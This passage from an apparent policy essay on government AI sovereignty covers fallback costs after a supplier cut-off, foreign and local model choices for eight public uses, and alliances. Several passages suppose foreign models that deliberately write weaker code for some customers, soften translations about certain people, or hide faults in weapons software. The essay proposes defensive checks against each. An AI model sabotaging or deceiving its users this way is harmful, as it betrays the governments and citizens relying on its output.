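| Each day costs $20,000 | $34,000 |
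| The fallback takes ten days to start | $160,000 |
| The fallback prevents only half of each day's loss | $170,000 |

The chance of a cut-off is the least reliable input, because a single order is too few to derive a rate from. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that June 2026 was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool that has worked. They also point to reports that other American developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced models. This evidence is a reason to set the chance above zero, but it isn't enough to estimate how far above.

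A government can calculate how likely a cut-off would have to be for a fallback to be worth its cost. If a fallback costs $100,000 a year and would save $3.4 million in a cut-off, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 3%, or one in 34 years. Ministers can then debate whether the risk is higher than that without agreeing on an exact figure.

At $340,000, this use could not justify its own installation of Kimi K3, which costs at least $1.1 million a year before staff. Four such uses could justify sharing one installation if it can serve them all at once, which is a good argument for a shared government fallback. A small office with modest needs may do just as well with a smaller model on a workstation.

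The formula assumes that every day costs the same, which is often wrong. As claims pile up at a benefits office, the eighteenth day does far more harm than the first. If the loss is $20,000 on the first day and rises by $20,000 each day, a one-day fallback is still worth $340,000 a year. But a fallback that takes a week keeps 84% of that value, compared with 65% if every day's loss were the same. The benefits office can therefore save money with a slower fallback, but the ambulance dispatcher cannot, because its losses come in the first minutes.

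A fallback also has to stay available when the main model is removed. A second American service would have helped in June 2026, when the order named only one company's models, but not if the order had covered every American provider. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model whose weights the organisation stores itself.

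### Eight uses

The table shows the results of the procedure for eight common or contested uses. The results are for a country with competent technical staff, no frontier developer of its own and no unusually serious dispute with either the United States or China.

| Use | Arrangement | Deciding question | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public leaflets | Foreign-hosted service | Checking: a bilingual reader can correct the text before printing | Review of medical and legal wording; a second supplier |
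| Office drafting | Foreign-hosted service for routine text; locally run foreign model for confidential text | Data | Software that keeps marked files off the hosted service; a named official signs |
| Writing government software | Foreign-hosted service or locally run foreign model | Checking: programs can test the code | Security scans, human review of sensitive parts, no passwords to live systems |
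| School tutor | Locally run foreign model, adapted to the curriculum; hosted service for mathematics | Values | Paired tests in every teaching language, published instructions, logs that teachers can read |
| Benefits decisions | Locally run foreign model in a fixed version, for advice only | Approval | Ordinary software calculates the amount; a person decides refusals; the office keeps the version for appeals |
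| Cyber defence | Best available foreign-hosted service, plus a locally run foreign model | Frontier capability | Network plans stay local; regular practice in switching |
| Power-grid control | No language model in control; a locally run model may advise | Approval | Simulation of every proposal, an operator's consent, separate protective equipment |
| Intelligence or weapons work | Domestically trained model where good enough; otherwise a disconnected copy from a trusted country | Data for intelligence; checking for weapons | Isolation, a second unrelated model, human authority over force |

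A domestically trained model would also be acceptable for most of these uses if it did the job well enough, and it does the job better for leaflets in Romansh. For the first three uses, though, its domestic origin would add little protection, because other safeguards already deal with the likely harm.

Using a foreign model to write **government software** is less dangerous than it looks, at least for an ordinary ministry. The model may write weaker code for some customers, but scanners can search for weaknesses whatever their cause. The ministry can also leave its name out of requests, which makes it less likely that the model will treat it differently from other customers. File names and comments can still identify the ministry, so it still needs the scans.

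**Benefits decisions** are hard because each one is small but the total is enormous. A claimant may be too ill or frightened to appeal, so the office can't count on complaints to reveal mistakes. In one good design, the model extracts facts from the documents and cites the page for each. Ordinary software then applies the formula in the law, and a caseworker decides any refusal. If the software approves only clear cases by itself, most of its mistakes cost the state money rather than leaving a family without any. Staff should still decide a random sample of cases from scratch, because caseworkers who see a recommendation first tend to follow it.

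Domestic control would not make the advice correct. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own chatbot for legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reliable proprietary model that looks up the relevant rules may sometimes be safer than a home-made one. For benefits, the same lookup can run on a local copy of a model, which keeps claimants' records away from a foreign government, an important protection for refugees from the provider's home country.

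**Cyber defence** benefits from the strongest model available, which may be foreign. In July 2025, for example, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be patched. But a country should be especially reluctant to send a list of its own unpatched systems abroad.

The agency can send public code and captured malware to a hosted frontier model and use a local one for network plans, unpatched flaws and incident records. The advice to use suppliers from two producing countries needs adjusting here, because sending the agency's requests to both American and Chinese companies would expose it to both countries. It can instead rent the American model and run the Chinese one itself, without an outside connection.

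**Power grids** already have certified control software and protective equipment that disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second. A language model is too slow and unpredictable to take over these functions, but it could help an operator plan repairs or make sense of hundreds of alarms after a storm. Grid operators can check a model's switching plans unusually well, because a simulator can calculate whether a plan would overload a line. A plan that passes the simulation and makes sense to the operator is reasonably safe to use, even if a foreign model wrote it. If the operator cannot understand the plan in time, the model should not be part of the decision, whether it is foreign or domestic.

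**Intelligence and weapons** share a row because both exclude ordinary hosted services, but they differ in what can go wrong. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the US National Security Agency does not use commercial interfaces for its sensitive intelligence work, even though the best providers are American. An agency translating intercepted messages can run a foreign open-weight model in a sealed room, where it cannot send anything out. The remaining danger is that the model omits or softens a message about certain people. To check for this, the agency can have a second model from an unrelated developer translate the same messages, and an analyst can consult the original wherever the translations differ.

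A hidden fault in a weapon might appear only in a war, when it is too late to correct. A defence ministry should exclude possible adversaries' models and any models derived from those. If no domestically trained model is good enough, a disconnected copy of a model from a trusted country is next best. The ministry also needs people who can test the model because, as techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues, a buyer that can't work out for itself how a system fails has to rely on the vendor. Presidential guidance in June 2026 told American national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, so even a country with frontier developers does not regard a domestic provider as sufficient.

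The table would change for a country in a different position. A government in open conflict with Beijing should be stricter about using Chinese models for software. One whose main dispute is with Washington should do more of its drafting on local machines. A country with very few technical staff may be safer with a well-run hosted service than with a neglected server of its own, unless the data can't be sent to one.

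### How this compares with published frameworks

Several frameworks cover the same ground but divide it differently.

| Framework | What it sorts | Main advice | What the six questions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Ways for a government to buy, adapt or build a model | Commercial models for non-sensitive or commodity tasks, more control for critical ones | Which consideration decides a particular case |
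| CSET | Countries' motives, and the layers of technology they build | Accept partial sovereignty and choose where to have it | A choice for each use |
| Song and colleagues | Layers of technology that a country should control, steer or depend on | Control what is too critical to outsource and manage the rest | A test of what is too critical |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | Forms of sovereignty that a country without frontier models can afford | Local servers, stored weights, several suppliers and negotiated access | Hidden behaviour and values alongside cut-off |

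Lu and colleagues come closest to matching each use to a degree of control. They tell governments to decide first how they will use a model, and they want stricter logging, human oversight and outside audits for higher-risk uses. They also set out seven perspectives, including sovereignty, security, cost and cultural fit, and leave each government to weigh them. This suits a national strategy, where priorities differ. For a single use, weighing them can hide a fatal problem. For example, low cost and good language support do not compensate for sending intercepted messages to a foreign company.

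Their rule that critical uses deserve more control is also doubtful for cyber defence. Cyber defence is critical, but a country that insisted on its own model would be defending itself with a weaker tool. The more critical a use is, the better its fallback must be, but criticality alone does not determine where the main model should come from.

Lu and colleagues note that in 2025 a few developers dominated uses such as translation, programming, law and health on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. They think a national model is unlikely to displace those developers and will do better where the market neglects public needs. This agrees with the table for translation and programming. In law and health, however, the concentration is a risk, because a few developers' decisions could affect many courts and hospitals at once.

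CSET asks whether a country wants national advantage, independence or influence, and which layers of the AI stack it builds at home. This can explain why India trains language models but rents American clouds, but not whether an Indian hospital should do the same. CSET also observes that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about controlling it. Sending every ordinary task to a committee would slow that adoption, so an office should be able to approve the use of AI for a leaflet in ten minutes.

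Song and colleagues write that a government can control a system directly, steer it through rules and purchasing, or depend on others. They divide dependence into a "maker" kind, where a country negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology, and a "taker" kind, where it adopts a system whole and can't modify or audit it. The distinction applies well to licensed local deployments. Two ministries may run the same model locally, but only one may have the right to test it, change its filters and keep it when the contract ends.

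Woodward and Rogoyski agree with the table on cyber defence and on storing model weights. They focus mainly on access, so they say less about a tutor's account of history or a caseworker's suspicion of fraud. Their advice is the best starting point for a government with no plan, because one shared local installation would serve half the uses in the table.

### Relying on allies

Governments often treat a close ally's models as nearly domestic. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls this weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies may control some of the data, chips, talent and energy behind a country's AI. Under strong sovereignty, the country controls all of these itself. He fears that if many countries pursue strong sovereignty, security agencies will take the money and talent, civilian and open research will suffer, and each country's defensive steps will make the others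 more defensive.

Other critics focus on waste and protectionism. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025) argues that forcing computing to stay in the country mostly disadvantages foreign companies, and that it undermines the leadership the United States and its partners could exercise together. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) grants that sovereign AI can help national security but warns of fragmented markets and of public money spent on duplicate or abandoned projects. It prefers "managed interdependence" and recommends pursuing it by mapping dependencies at each layer, using several suppliers and requiring systems that can move between them.

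Allies also gain from working together. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) calls for coalitions with compatible standards and shared public institutions. A small country can't test every new model properly, but ten could divide the work. Forces that fight together need systems that can exchange information, which is harder if each country insists on using its own.

These are good arguments against making everything at home, but weaker ones for trusting an ally never to interrupt a service. In June 2026 allies lost access along with everyone else. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, and that shared values and security interests were no longer enough to secure help. Which countries count as close allies can also change. The American chip rules of January 2025 gave 18 countries preferential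 access and limited access for some other allies, but the next administration withdrew the rules four months later.

Before the order, many countries developing AI were already preparing for Washington to change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage, according to a February 2026 article in Lawfare. Frazier, who regrets this hedging, cites Canada's doubts about buying F-35 fighters that would need maintenance in the United States.

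An alliance is therefore better evidence about some risks than others. An ally has little reason to sabotage a partner's software and much to lose if caught, so a model from a trusted country is less likely to contain hidden behaviour. But an ally may still restrict exports for domestic reasons, as the United States did in June, or want to read a partner's trade files. A government can reasonably choose an allied model for weapons work, where sabotage is the main concern, and still insist on a disconnected copy.

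Formal guarantees could help. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies, as they do for energy supplies. But Stanford FSI reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, so promises matter less than mutual leverage. India has data that American companies want and Brazil has energy, but many smaller states have nothing comparable. Leverage may also work only once, because a provider that has been pressured will look for other sources.

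Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology. Pax Silica is an American-led grouping with 24 signatories that covers chips, minerals, energy and supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says the grouping can help members withstand Chinese pressure, but that American interests and a highly transactional administration shape it. The European Union joined in late June 2026, after France initially objected.

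Middle powers could instead pool their purchasing and build an alternative on open models and varied hardware. Stanford FSI thinks this would work only if enough of them agreed on standards, and expects Washington to offer individual countries separate deals that would weaken the group. On a smaller scale, two neighbours could store the same open weights and agree to run each other's essential services if either lost its data centre. Each would have to keep confidential uses out of the arrangement or accept that the other might read the data.

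The procedure meets most of the critics' concerns because it leaves ordinary work open to foreign suppliers. A Dutch ministry can rent an American model for drafting and keep a backup without abandoning the alliance with the United States. Such preparation also makes a future dispute less dangerous, because neither government would have to settle it while hospitals waited for service to resume.

### The case against any foreign dependence

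Some people think this concedes far too much. According to Chatham House, South Korea's lead AI strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The reasoning, as Frazier describes it, is that as AI becomes more central to national power, any dependence becomes a weakness that politicians will find hard to defend. Frazier himself dislikes where this reasoning leads.

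This view is right about a few uses, such as weapons software, where a ministry may be unable to find a hidden fault in advance or recover once it appears. It is also right that dependence can grow unnoticed. A country that rents every model for ten years may find that it no longer has anyone who can run one. Lu and colleagues call this loss "capability debt", and the fallback formula leaves it out.

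As a rule for all uses, however, it would require something that no country has. American developers rely on Taiwanese factories for their chips, and those factories rely on Dutch machines. A domestic provider does not guarantee service either, since the June order also cut off American customers. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) concludes that managing the risks of dependence works better than building every layer from scratch.

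Refusing foreign models also carries risks. If a health service waits five years for a national model, its patients go without the benefits a foreign one could have provided. A security agency that refuses the best tools leaves attackers free to use tools it lacks. In a foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues, the former British prime minister Tony Blair calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. His claim is reasonable for agencies that defend networks, but too strong for offices that use AI to write letters.

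The money is usually better spent on skills that remain useful whichever model a country runs. Lu and colleagues recommend small training projects, national test sets and trial installations, which keep open the option of building more later. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) adds that partnerships should build long-term domestic capacity as well as provide access today. For instance, a contract for a licensed local deployment could require the supplier to train local engineers until they can install, test and repair the system without help. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, describes domestic investment as a hedge for a country's most sensitive work and says home-grown models have mostly disappointed.
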